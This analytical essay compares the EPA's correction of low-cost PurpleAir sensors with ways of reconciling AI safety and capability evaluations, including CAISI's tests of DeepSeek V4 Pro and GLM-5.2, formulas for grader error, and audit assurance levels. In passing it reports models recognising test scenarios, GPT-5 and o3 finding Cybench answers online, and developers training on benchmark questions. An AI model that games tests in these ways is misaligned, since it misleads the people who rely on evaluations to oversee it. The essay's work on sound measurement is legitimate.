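Later tests mostly support the EPA's formula. *Validation of PurpleAir PM2.5 Sensors in Temperate Urban Environments* reports a trial of 21 old and new sensors on a university roof in Pennsylvania in 2024 and 2025, where a version of the formula was the most accurate of the corrections tried. In a 14-day test in Colorado, described in *Characterizing Particulate Matter Impacts of Smoke From 2022 to 2023 Agricultural Burning*, the formula reduced the average gap between sensor and monitor from 3.62 to 2.03 µg/m³. However, the corrected readings followed the monitor's rises and falls less closely, with the correlation dropping from 0.85 to 0.64.

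The EPA had few sites in the Southeast, the most humid part of the country. In *Calibration of PurpleAir low-cost particulate matter sensors* (2024), Mathieu-Campbell, Guo and colleagues fitted a model for warm, humid regions whose errors were 16% to 23% smaller than the national formula's.

### A worked example

Suppose a sensor reads 60 µg/m³ at 40% humidity:

0.524 × 60 − 0.0862 × 40 + 5.75 = 31.44 − 3.45 + 5.75 ≈ 33.7 µg/m³

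What this means for the public depends on the Air Quality Index, the EPA's colour-coded scale for daily pollution. EPA's *Final Updates to the Air Quality Index (AQI) for Particulate Matter* (2024) gives the ranges that have applied since May 2024, in µg/m³:

| Category | Since May 2024 | Before |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0–9.0 | 0–12.0 |
| Moderate | 9.1–35.4 | 12.1–35.4 |
| Unhealthy for Sensitive Groups | 35.5–55.4 | 35.5–55.4 |
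| Unhealthy | 55.5–125.4 | 55.5–150.4 |
| Very Unhealthy | 125.5–225.4 | 150.5–250.4 |
| Hazardous | 225.5 and above | 250.5 and above |

These ranges are still current. A federal appeals court upheld the 2024 rule in June 2026, according to *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule* (King, 2026).

The correction lowers the reading from 60 to 33.7, which moves it down two categories, from Unhealthy to Moderate. Someone who trusted the raw figure might well cancel a school sports day that could safely go ahead.

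The corrected category is also uncertain, because the next category up starts only 1.8 µg/m³ higher, less than the formula's typical error. At 10% humidity, the same raw reading corrects to 36.3 µg/m³, which is Unhealthy for Sensitive Groups.

In the tests on withheld states, corrected daily readings fell in the right air quality category 91% of the time, one category too high 6% of the time, and one too low 3% of the time. Barkjohn and colleagues used the older category ranges. The boundary between Good and Moderate has since moved from 12 to 9 µg/m³, and 9 was the average level in their data. More readings now lie close to a boundary, so the share in the right category would probably be somewhat lower.

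### Where the correction fails

Jaffe and colleagues tested the formula on 50 episodes of heavy pollution, pairing each sensor with an official monitor that was 5.4 km away on average. They also tested a later EPA formula, designed for extreme smoke. The averages over all the hours of each type, in µg/m³, were:

| Pollution | Official monitors | 2021 formula | Later formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter air in cities | 33.9 | 28.7 | 30.3 |
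| Smoke | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.3 |
| Dust | 30.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

In dust, the corrected readings were five to six times too low. Dust particles are large, so they scatter little light for their mass, and many never reach the laser because the fan is weak. The raw readings were therefore already too low, and the correction formula, which was designed to reduce readings that were too high, lowered them further.

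All six dust episodes came from one cloud of Saharan dust that crossed the southern US in June 2020, so they would be weak evidence by themselves. But the same shortfall appeared in more than three years of data from Keeler, California, a town beside a dry lake bed, where the sensor and the monitor were only metres apart.

The sensor readings rose and fell with the dust, so a simple multiplier looked promising. Jaffe and colleagues tried one at Keeler. When the sensor counted fewer than 190 particles above 0.3 micrometres for each one above 5 micrometres, they treated the air as dusty and multiplied the corrected reading by 5.6. The average error in dusty hours fell from 51.4 to 1.3 µg/m³.

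The rule worked much less well elsewhere. On the original 50 episodes, it moderately improved four of the six dust cases, but it also mistook smoke for dust, which made the corrected readings in some smoke episodes roughly four to six times too high. Jaffe and colleagues concluded that the rule was not a useful correction for most public sensors. Someone who already knows the air is full of dust can multiply the reading by 5.6, but the sensor's particle counts are too crude to identify dust reliably.

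In extreme smoke, above roughly 300 µg/m³, the sensor's reading no longer rises in proportion to the real concentration, and the 2021 formula gives figures that are too low. For *Correction and Accuracy of PurpleAir PM2.5 Measurements for Extreme Wildfire Smoke* (2022), Barkjohn, Holder and colleagues gathered hourly data from 27 sensors, 15 of them in places affected by smoke. They wanted the simplest formula that kept average bias within 10% at every boundary of the Air Quality Index and at 500 µg/m³, the level above which California requires employers to have outdoor workers wear respirators.

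No single formula managed this, so the team joined two. They kept the 2021 formula for raw readings below 570 and blended it into a curve that takes over completely at 611:

PM2.5 = 0.000421 × raw² + 0.392 × raw + 3.44

For a raw reading of 1,000, the curve gives about 816 µg/m³, while the 2021 formula gives about 525 µg/m³ at 50% humidity, more than a third lower.

The curve removed the average bias around 500 µg/m³, but individual hourly readings can still be far off. Between 400 and 600 µg/m³, Barkjohn and colleagues found a root mean square error of 89 µg/m³, based on only 230 hours of data. They did not use the Teledyne T640, a common type of approved official monitor, as a reference during smoke events because it is itself unreliable at high concentrations.

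Jaffe and colleagues found that the version of the new formula on the EPA's public map was better than the old formula above 300 µg/m³ but read somewhat too high between 150 and 300. That explains the 77.3 for smoke in the table.

### The Fire and Smoke Map

In August 2020, the EPA and the US Forest Service began showing corrected PurpleAir readings on a public website, the Fire and Smoke Map. By July 2022 the map included nearly 13,000 sensors and had received more than 24 million visits, according to EPA (2022), and Google Maps had started using the correction too.

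The map shows official and independent measurements together but keeps them distinct. Large circles are permanent official monitors, medium circles marked "T" are temporary monitors that agencies set up near fires, and small circles are sensors. AirNow, the government's air-quality information service, describes what happens to a PurpleAir reading before it appears:

1. The software removes sensors that their owners have labelled as indoor.
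2. It discards a reading if the two channels differ by more than 5 µg/m³ and by more than 70%. The percentage is looser than in the 2021 study because hourly readings are noisier than daily ones.
3. It averages the channels and applies the extended correction.
4. It combines the last 12 hours into a weighted average and converts the result into a category of the Air Quality Index.

Local agencies can also flag a sensor that is next to a source of smoke, in the wrong place on the map or plainly broken, and the map's operators may remove it. The operators need this check because private individuals own most of the sensors. Trained staff placed and maintained the sensors in the 2021 study, so a typical sensor on the map may well be less accurate than the study's figures suggest.

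The EPA has since added other sensors. Its *Technical Approaches for the Sensor Data*, updated in August 2026, lists sensors made by Clarity, which have their own calibration, and provisionally includes networks that Oregon and Washington State run. The EPA requires evidence of a new network's performance before adding it.

According to AirNow, the EPA still doesn't use sensor data for any regulatory purpose. To decide whether an area meets the limits of 9 and 35 µg/m³, the agency relies on official monitors, which must pass extensive tests and meet rules on where and how they are run. A family can use a neighbour's PurpleAir to decide whether to close the windows, but the same readings can't be used to find their county in breach of the law. This division seems sensible, because the harm is usually small and brief if the map is one category out for an afternoon, whereas a mistaken finding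 that a county has broken the limit could impose costs on it for years.

### The conditions that made correction work

The EPA's success depended on several conditions, and the failures mostly occurred where one of them did not hold.

1. There was an accepted reference. Agencies agreed that the quantity of interest was the mass of particles in the air, and they had instruments that measured it more accurately than the sensors did. The reference didn't have to be perfect.
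2. The paired readings were of the same air at the same time. This is why the 2021 team refused to use sensors whose location nobody could confirm.
3. Sensors of the same model erred in the same way. Barkjohn and colleagues say that a single national formula was possible only because the laser units agree so closely with one another. If each unit had its own pattern of error, each would need its own collocation.
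4. The sensor recorded the main cause of its error. A PurpleAir measures humidity well enough to correct for it. It does not measure particle size well enough to correct for dust.
5. The data covered the conditions in which people would use the sensors. Where they did not, as in extreme smoke, the formula needed more data and a new shape. Only three of the 2021 sites were rural, although rural areas have the fewest official monitors and arguably need the sensors most.
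6. There was a way to catch broken units. No formula can correct for a spider, but a second channel usually reveals one. Most other sensors have only one channel, and Barkjohn and colleagues doubt that all of them could reach the same quality.
7. The team tested the formula on places and periods that it had not used for fitting. The dust rule from Keeler looked excellent until Jaffe and colleagues did this.
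8. The relationship between reading and reality stayed fairly stable. Sensors up to two years old showed no large decline in the 2021 data, though EPA guidance warns that accuracy may fall with age or in heavy pollution. The air itself also stays the same when somebody measures it, since a smoke particle cannot detect a monitor and behave differently near one.

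## Whether AI evaluations can be corrected in the same way

A corrected PurpleAir reading predicts what an official monitor would have shown in the same place. The equivalent for AI would be a formula that takes a university's harm rate for a model and predicts what an accepted test would have found. The case for such a formula rests on five premises:

1. The two tests measure the same quantity.
2. An accepted reference exists.
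3. The less trusted test errs in a stable way, so a formula fitted on past models also works on the next one.
4. Enough models have results from both tests to fit the formula.
5. The model behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it.

These assumptions hold well enough for fine particles in most weather. For AI, most fail unless testers arrange their work to make them true. A general correction formula is probably not yet possible, though a narrower correction for grading mistakes does work.

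### Testing the premises

Tests that share a name often measure different things. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected 5,371 scores that developers had published for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. For 38 of the benchmarks, which held about a third of the scores, it was unclear whether developers had used the same version and settings. Lin and Lin put all the scores on a common scale, but they acknowledge that this does not remove differences in questions, metrics and settings. Still, this premise is the easiest to satisfy, because two groups who want comparable results can agree on the questions, metrics and settings before they start.

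An accepted reference is harder to find for AI risk than for particle pollution, because technicians can weigh the particles on a filter but can't measure a model's danger directly. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) notes that properties such as capability, robustness and alignment overlap or lack clear definitions. Testers have to infer them from indirect signs, much as psychologists infer intelligence from test answers. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that drew on a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, concludes that current ways of measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision.

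Some test results can be checked against a fact, such as whether an exploit works. In ExploitBench, the test of browser attacks that CAISI gave GLM-5.2, software checks for 16 signs of progress, from crashing the browser's JavaScript engine to running any code the attacker chooses. A success proves that the model has the ability, as long as it did not cheat, but a failure may only mean that the tester gave it too little help. For dangerous abilities, the best available reference is therefore often the highest score that holds up under inspection, whoever obtained it, and no formula is needed. This does not help with refusals, because people disagree about which answers are harmful.

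The EPA could use one national formula because PurpleAir's laser units all err in much the same way, but an AI tester's error can change from one model to the next. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt from Z.ai that specifies the answer's format. Scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt, so a tester who left it out would have underrated GLM-5.2. A formula fitted on other models could not have corrected this error.

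A few errors look stable. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, CAISI averages scores differently from the foundation that runs the benchmark. A reader's comment under *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, compares the two sets of scores. CAISI scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 63%, and the foundation scored it at about 69%. For GPT-5.5, the scores were 79% and 85%. The gap is about six points both times, so adding six points to CAISI's score for another model might be a fair correction on this benchmark. Two pairs of scores are very little evidence, though, and testers could remove this error by averaging scores in the same way.

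For nearly every combination of model and benchmark on the public record, only one party has reported a score, so paired results are scarce. The largest matched set may be Lin and Lin's, which pairs 824 scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs benchmarks itself, with the developer's published score for the same model and benchmark. The pairs cover 13 benchmarks, an average of about 63 each, which could be enough to fit a straight line. Lin and Lin used them to study how much weight repeated measurements should get, and did not estimate how far developers' scores are above or below outsiders'. The benchmarks that Artificial Analysis runs in their data all test ability in areas like science, coding and tool use, and none tests whether a model helps with harmful requests.

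There may be no pair of results to compare for the risks that regulators care about most. CAISI noted that Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

Developers choose which scores to publish, so missing scores matter more than they would if they were missing at random. Lin and Lin tested this effect on BIG-bench, an older collection of tasks with nearly complete results. They hid three-quarters of the scores, ranked the models on the rest and compared the ranking with results on held-back tasks. The correlation was 0.17 when they hid scores at random. It fell to 0.11 when high scores were much more likely to stay visible, as they would be if developers mostly published their successes.

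The last premise fails in two ways. A model may recognise a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro noted in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Developers can also react to a benchmark by training their models on its questions or similar ones. *How far behind are open models?* found that the best open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind the best closed models on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. It interprets this difference as a sign that makers of open models train on the public questions, perhaps unintentionally. If regulators relied on a correction formula for a public benchmark, developers would have a reason to train harder on it, and the formula would soon be out of date.

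### When the developer's number is the reference

The main objection to correcting independent results is that they would usually be corrected against the developer's own result. The EPA checked household sensors against monitors that public agencies used for regulation. Correcting a university's result towards a developer's is more like calibrating sensors in homes near a factory against the factory's own monitor.

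Suppose a regulator gathers 30 models that both universities and developers have tested. The harm rates average 9% in the universities' tests and 2% in the developers' tests. The simplest correction multiplies each university result by 2/9, so a university result of 18% for a new model becomes 4%. But if the developers' graders miss half of all harmful answers, the true average is 4%, and the corrected results will be about half of what they should be.

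This happens with any formula fitted in this way, because fitting makes the corrected results agree with the reference on average:

developer's result = truth + developer's bias

corrected independent result ≈ truth + developer's bias

The correction replaces the university's bias with the developer's. The more harm the developer misses, the more the formula lowers the university's figure. The two results then agree because one was fitted to the other, but the agreement looks like confirmation. The EPA had a mild version of this problem with some of its automatic monitors, but it could find their errors by weighing filters, and there is no equivalent check for a harm rate.

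This objection seems to rule out using a developer's safety results as the reference. Using a government institute's results would avoid the developer's conflict of interest, but the institutes test few models, and sometimes test versions that the public cannot use.

Developers' results still have one good use, which is to check an outsider's set-up. A developer wants its model to look capable, so the capability scores it publishes are unlikely to be too low. If an outsider gets the same score, its set-up probably isn't limiting the model's performance. This check is much weaker for harm rates, because a developer wants to report low ones.

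Testers can also look for errors directly instead of fitting a formula to someone's results. For example, both groups can run the same questions on the same model and then explain any difference, without assuming in advance who is wrong. An open-weight model suits this because everyone can download the same unchanging file. If two groups get different harm rates from it on the same questions, the cause must be chance or something in how they test. Developers will learn the questions if the set stays in use for long, so someone has to keep replacing them.

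The groups can also exchange transcripts, the full records of what the model did. When CAISI reviewed transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved puzzles by finding the answers online in three instances, and OpenAI's o3 had done so in one. In one instance, GPT-5 submitted an answer from an online write-up of the puzzle. The other nine models that CAISI checked had not done this, so no single correction to Cybench scores would have been right for all eleven. Testers who read the transcripts can remove the affected results. Developers may object that transcripts contain dangerous instructions, and testers may want to keep their questions secret, so a regulator might have to read the transcripts in confidence.

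A neutral laboratory could do the testing for both sides. Song and colleagues recommend that such testing be blind in both directions, so the evaluator can't access the model's parameters and the developer can't tell which tests are running. This would make it much harder to prepare a model for the test. But a neutral laboratory can still choose poor benchmarks, and people may trust its mistakes more than a developer's. CAISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models are probably the closest example of neutral testing so far, although few people in China would consider an American agency neutral.

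### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released V4 Pro as an open-weight model in April 2026. DeepSeek's published results put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then roughly two months old. In its own evaluation, CAISI (2026) found V4 about level with GPT-5, which was roughly eight months old.

CAISI first checked its set-up by running the model itself with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. This was a small-scale collocation, in which two testers put the same questions to the same model. Because the scores matched, a faulty server or a wrong setting is unlikely to explain the six-month difference.

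However, GPQA-Diamond only tests how the model answers questions. In the hacking and software tests, the model works as an agent, with tools and a limited token budget, so the match on GPQA-Diamond is not evidence that the agent set-up was sound. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on one of these tests, SWE-Bench Verified, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, agent software and budgets.

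CAISI then ran nine benchmarks in five fields. It had committed to the overall set in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made V4 look bad. It describes two of the benchmarks, PortBench and its version of ARC-AGI-2, as held out, meaning developers should not have been able to train on them.

| Benchmark | What it tests | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 32% (estimate) | 46% | 71% |
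| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported software bugs | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
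| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |

To turn these scores into one figure, CAISI used a method based on item response theory, which examiners use to compare students and questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is:

*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. It succeeds 73% of the time if its ability is 1 higher than the difficulty, and 88% of the time if it is 2 higher. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded results, which for CAISI came from 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

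The models don't all have to take the same tests. If one model took tests A and B and another took B and C, their results on B link them, which makes it possible to estimate how the first would have done on C. This is the nearest thing in AI testing to a correction formula. It can adjust for one group of models having taken harder tests than another, but not for a developer having trained its model on the questions, because the resulting high score looks the same as one that reflects ability.

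CAISI reports ability on a scale where every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take about 28. The 199-point gap between V4 and Opus 4.6 multiplies the odds by about 3.1, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time.

A single ability figure doesn't describe V4 very well. V4 did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics, and trailed it by 14 to 17 points on three others. The overall gap therefore depends on how much each benchmark counts. CAISI gave the five fields equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning, counted as much as the three mathematics tests together. If these weights apply to the nine benchmarks alone, the three on which V4 trailed badly carried half the total,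 though the fit also included older benchmarks, so the true share may differ. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, had already warned in April that treating the gap as a single distance hides which abilities the models have.

### Criticism of the eight-month figure

In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) trace the gap to the same three benchmarks and point to a problem with each. CAISI keeps PortBench private. It ran V4 on only part of the hacking test and used the item-response model to estimate the full score. It also scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

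The point about ARC-AGI-2 is fairly weak, since CAISI scored all the models the same way and its figures for both American models were about six points below the official ones. The hacking estimate matters more because it was V4's only result in one of the five fields, and CAISI does not state how many of the 285 puzzles V4 attempted.

PortBench is private, so DeepSeek could not train on its tasks, which is a good reason to trust the score. But outsiders can't check whether the tasks are fair or the grading is right. CAISI says it will publish a detailed description. It could also let a few outside experts inspect the tasks in confidence, or publish a sample and then stop using those tasks.

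Brand and Lambert also argue that CAISI's agent software is too simple. It gives the model a command line and a fixed budget, whereas developers train their models to work inside products such as Claude Code. This is a reasonable complaint about the absolute scores, but its effect on the gap is less clear, because better software would probably help the American models too. Brand believes that open models are closer to closed ones than Lambert does.

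Other estimates of the lag help to show where the disagreement comes from:

| Basis for the estimate | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's published results for V4 | About 2 months |
| Epoch AI's index, open models since January 2025 | 3–7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks, open models | 4–6 months |
| CAISI's nine benchmarks, V4 | About 8 months |
| Eight private benchmarks, open models | 8–10 months |

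Brand and Lambert cite the Epoch AI index, which also uses item response theory. The figures for public and private benchmarks come from *How far behind are open models?*, which took most of its data from Epoch AI, so these estimates aren't fully independent.

The lag is longest on tests that developers could not easily have seen, and shortest on tests that DeepSeek chose. This suggests that most of the difference between the two-month and eight-month figures comes from the choice of benchmarks rather than from a mistake by DeepSeek or CAISI. A regulator who wants to know how V4 will do on unfamiliar tasks should give more weight to CAISI's figure.

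Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* gives two reasons. First, some testers run open models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this by running V4 itself. Second, testers have to send their questions to a closed model's developer, so American developers could have seen some of the questions in ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench.

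Sources also disagree about the trend. CAISI found that the gap between American and Chinese models was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that the gap has stayed roughly constant on Artificial Analysis's index, and suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. But *How far behind are open models?*, whose writers have no obvious stake in American policy, also found that the gap had grown since January 2025. The evidence suggests that V4 was well over two months behind. Whether it was nearer five months or nine depends on which tasks matter.

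No formula could have converted DeepSeek's figure of two months into CAISI's figure of eight, because the difference depends on which benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish. DeepSeek can choose different ones for its next model.

### GLM-5.2 and a changing yardstick

CAISI used the same method on GLM-5.2 in July 2026 and found it about level overall with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2 came out. In hacking, GLM-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

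It is tempting to conclude that Chinese models had narrowed the gap from eight months to six. But CAISI had changed its benchmarks in the meantime. ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had done badly, was gone, and ExploitBench was new. On the eight benchmarks that CAISI reported for both Chinese models, their scores were very similar:

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (estimate) | 39.3% |
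| PortBench | 43.8% | 41.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 73.6% | 75.3% |
| FrontierScience | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97.1% | 98.6% |
| PUMaC 2024 | 96.4% | 95.5% |
| SMT 2025 | 95.7% | 97.8% |

Only the hacking puzzles show a difference of more than about two points, and V4's score on them is an estimate. Some of the apparent progress may therefore come from the change of benchmarks. CAISI had good reason to add ExploitBench, which is closer to real attacks than most puzzles. But anyone comparing the two lags should first recalculate both on the benchmarks they share.

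The GLM-5.2 report also prints the claims of the developer, Z.ai, next to CAISI's own results instead of averaging the two. CAISI agreed with Z.ai that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. It disputed the company's comparison with Opus 4.7 and 4.8, because GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, where even the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in May. Presenting the results this way is more useful to a regulator than a single corrected score, since it shows which claim failed and on what evidence.

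Later in July, the British and American institutes used the same scale for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench's 41 tasks alone, so the estimate is less certain than those for other models. They also ran a simulated attack on a company network, in which K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2. Both tests put K3 ahead of GLM-5.2, which gives some support to the ranking.

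Even a government's figure can change slightly between reports. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Two weeks later, the K3 assessment, which NIST published, gave the score as 24% without explaining the change. The difference is too small to affect either report's conclusions, but an independent evaluator who got 24% in early July might have been told to lower it.

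### Correcting for the grader

Correction works best on the grading of an AI test, because most of the premises can be made true there. The answers are stored text, so they don't change between gradings. Experts can provide a reference that doesn't come from the developer, although they disagree about borderline cases. A regulator can create as many pairs of grades as it is willing to pay for, by having experts grade answers that the automatic grader has already graded.

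Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes. The flagged answers are a mixture of real harms and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

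Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The formula works only if the grader is better than chance, meaning its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1.

Take the earlier example, in which a university found harm in 9% of 200 answers and a developer found it in 2% of 500. If the university's grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.94, the corrected rate is:

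(0.09 + 0.94 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.94 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.89 ≈ 3.4%

Small changes in the grader's error rates have large effects:

| Observed rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, 9% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 3.4% |
| University, 9% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 6.5% |
| University, 9% | 0.80 | 0.97 | 7.8% |
| University, 9% | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0% |
| Developer, 2% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 4.0% |
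| Developer, 2% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 2.0% |

Specificity matters so much because nearly all the answers are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. With a specificity of 0.91, false alarms alone would account for the university's whole 9%. If the developer's grader misses half the harms, the true rate is 4% rather than the original 2%. But if it also flags one harmless answer in 100, the two errors roughly cancel out and the true rate is about 2%.

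The outcome of the dispute can depend on which grader the regulator checks. If the regulator checks only the university's grader and finds a specificity of 0.94, the university's rate falls from 9% to 3.4%, and the developer's 2% looks roughly right. If it checks only the developer's grader and finds that this grader misses half the harms, the developer's rate rises from 2% to 4%, but the university's 9% still looks alarming. If it checks both, the corrected rates are 3.4% and 4.0%, and the disagreement disappears.

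With a specificity of 0.97, the university's rate is 6.5%, and a gap of 2.5 points remains. Correction also increases the sampling error, because it divides by a number smaller than 1. The standard error of the gap rises from 2.1 points to about 2.5, so the remaining gap is about one standard error, which chance could easily produce. This calculation assumes that the regulator knows the graders' error rates exactly, so the real uncertainty is larger.

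False alarms take much less work to find than misses. The university's grader flagged 18 answers, few enough for an expert to read them all. If the grader's specificity is 0.94, about 6 of the 18 will be real harms, and if it is 0.97, about 12 will be. The harms that the developer's grader missed are among the 490 answers it passed. If it misses half of the harms, there are about 10 in that group, so an expert would have to read about 49 answers for each one found.

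A regulator that checks only the 18 flagged answers can never raise a harm rate, so it will tend to side with whichever party reported less harm, usually the developer. The regulator also needs to check a random sample of the answers that each grader passed.

The samples have to be fairly large. If experts read 200 harmless answers and find that the grader passed 94% of them, the 95% interval for its specificity runs from about 0.91 to 0.97. The university's corrected rate could then be anything from zero to nearly 7%. With 2,000 harmless answers, the range narrows to between 2.2% and 4.5%. The university's test has only 200 answers, so it makes more sense for experts to read them all than to use the formula. The formula is worth using on larger tests such as Cisco's single-turn test, which produced about 30,000 answers.

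Error rates from one model may not apply to another. One of the graders that Wan and colleagues tested missed many fake news stories from Llama 3, and such a grader will look more sensitive when tested on a model that rarely writes fake news. So experts should grade the disputed model's answers to the same kinds of request. The formula also does not account for the other explanations for the 2% and 9% figures, such as a different model version or number of attempts.

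Official testers should publish these figures too. CAISI gives no error rates for the model graders in its GLM-5.2 report, so nobody can apply the formula to its results. Britain's AISI already compares its graders with human experts, so it should have most of the data it needs to publish a sensitivity and a specificity next to each harm rate.

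## Grading measurements by quality and matching grades to uses

When nobody can correct a measurement, a regulator can still decide what it is good enough for. A data-quality tier is a grade that states which decisions a measurement may support. Tiers make sense because the harm from a mistake depends on the decision it leads to. A false alarm that leads to an inspection wastes a few days of work, but one that leads to a ban may cost a company millions. A measurement too weak to justify a penalty can therefore still justify a warning or an inspection.

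### Tiers for air measurements

The EPA keeps cheap sensors for public advice, and EPA's *Air Sensor Performance Targets and Testing Protocols* describes how it judges whether one is good enough for that job, which it calls "non-regulatory supplemental and informational monitoring". The agency published targets for fine particles and ozone in 2021, and added coarser particles and three other gases in 2024. Duvall, in *Highlights on U.S. EPA Efforts on Developing Performance Testing Protocols and Targets*, lists the first two sets:

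| Measure | What it shows | Fine particles | Ozone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | How much identical sensors differ | 5 µg/m³ or 30% at most | 5 parts per billion (ppb) or 30% at most |
| Slope | How much the reading rises when the true level rises by 1 | 0.65 to 1.35 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Intercept | The reading when the true level is zero | −5 to 5 µg/m³ | −5 to 5 ppb |
| R² | How closely the sensor follows the official monitor's rises and falls | At least 0.70 | At least 0.80 |
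| Root mean square error | The typical error | 7 µg/m³ or 30% at most | 5 ppb at most |

An uncorrected PurpleAir sensor misses two of the particle targets, with a slope of about 1.9 and an error of 8 µg/m³. The EPA's formula cuts the error to 3 µg/m³, well within the target. But correction can make other measures worse. In the short Colorado trial, it reduced the average error but lowered R² (the square of the correlation) from 0.72, which just meets the target, to 0.41, which is far below it.

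The particle targets are loose. In a place with mostly clean air, a sensor with a slope of 1.35 and no intercept could meet all of them. On a day when the true level was 35 µg/m³, it would read about 47, one category too high on the Air Quality Index. That error is tolerable for someone deciding whether to go for a run, but the sensor would be useless for deciding whether a county had broken the 24-hour limit, which is also 35 µg/m³.

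European law grades measurements too. Under the EU's 2024 air-quality directive, authorities must use fixed measurements, the most accurate kind, wherever pollution exceeds an assessment threshold. They may add indicative measurements, which are allowed more uncertainty. In cleaner areas, indicative measurements or computer modelling can be enough. The European technical specification CEN/TS 17660 sorts sensors into three classes. The best class is suitable for indicative measurements, the middle class for rougher estimates, and the lowest for informal uses such as education. *What do the USEPA performance protocols for low-cost air quality sensors mean*, published by the sensor maker Clarity, notes that European and British targets for indicative monitoring apply to every kind of instrument, while the EPA wrote its targets specifically for low-cost sensors.

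### Assurance levels for AI audits

The closest AI counterpart is a set of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed in January 2026. At higher levels, auditors have examined more evidence themselves and relied less on the company's statements. Cost estimates for the levels are rough.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditors see | What a reader must still take on trust |
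|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of the model through the API, with safety filters on and off; the model's written reasoning; some internal documents | The company's statements are true, its practice matches its documents, and it has no undisclosed systems |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the model's workings; samples of training and test logs; the company's full safety arguments; records of decisions; staff in several departments | The samples are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditors |
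| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The full workings of every model; training data; live monitoring; any system or decision they ask about | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records of all computing; the hardware itself; company sites, at short notice | Nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks or broken well-studied encryption |

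For a regulator with two conflicting results, the biggest step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but may miss those that only skilled elicitation reveals. At AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the developer's own tests, so they can catch a developer that published only its best results. They also check that the model they are testing is the one customers get. These checks would settle several of the disputes a regulator otherwise has to resolve from published reports.

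*Frontier AI Auditing* describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a minimum for all frontier developers, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It projected that AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026, and the top two levels in 2027 at the earliest, if companies and governments invested soon. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would pay the auditors, and a certificate would lapse automatically after a significant change to the system. This expiry rule seems worth having at every level, because a developer can update a model a week after the audit.

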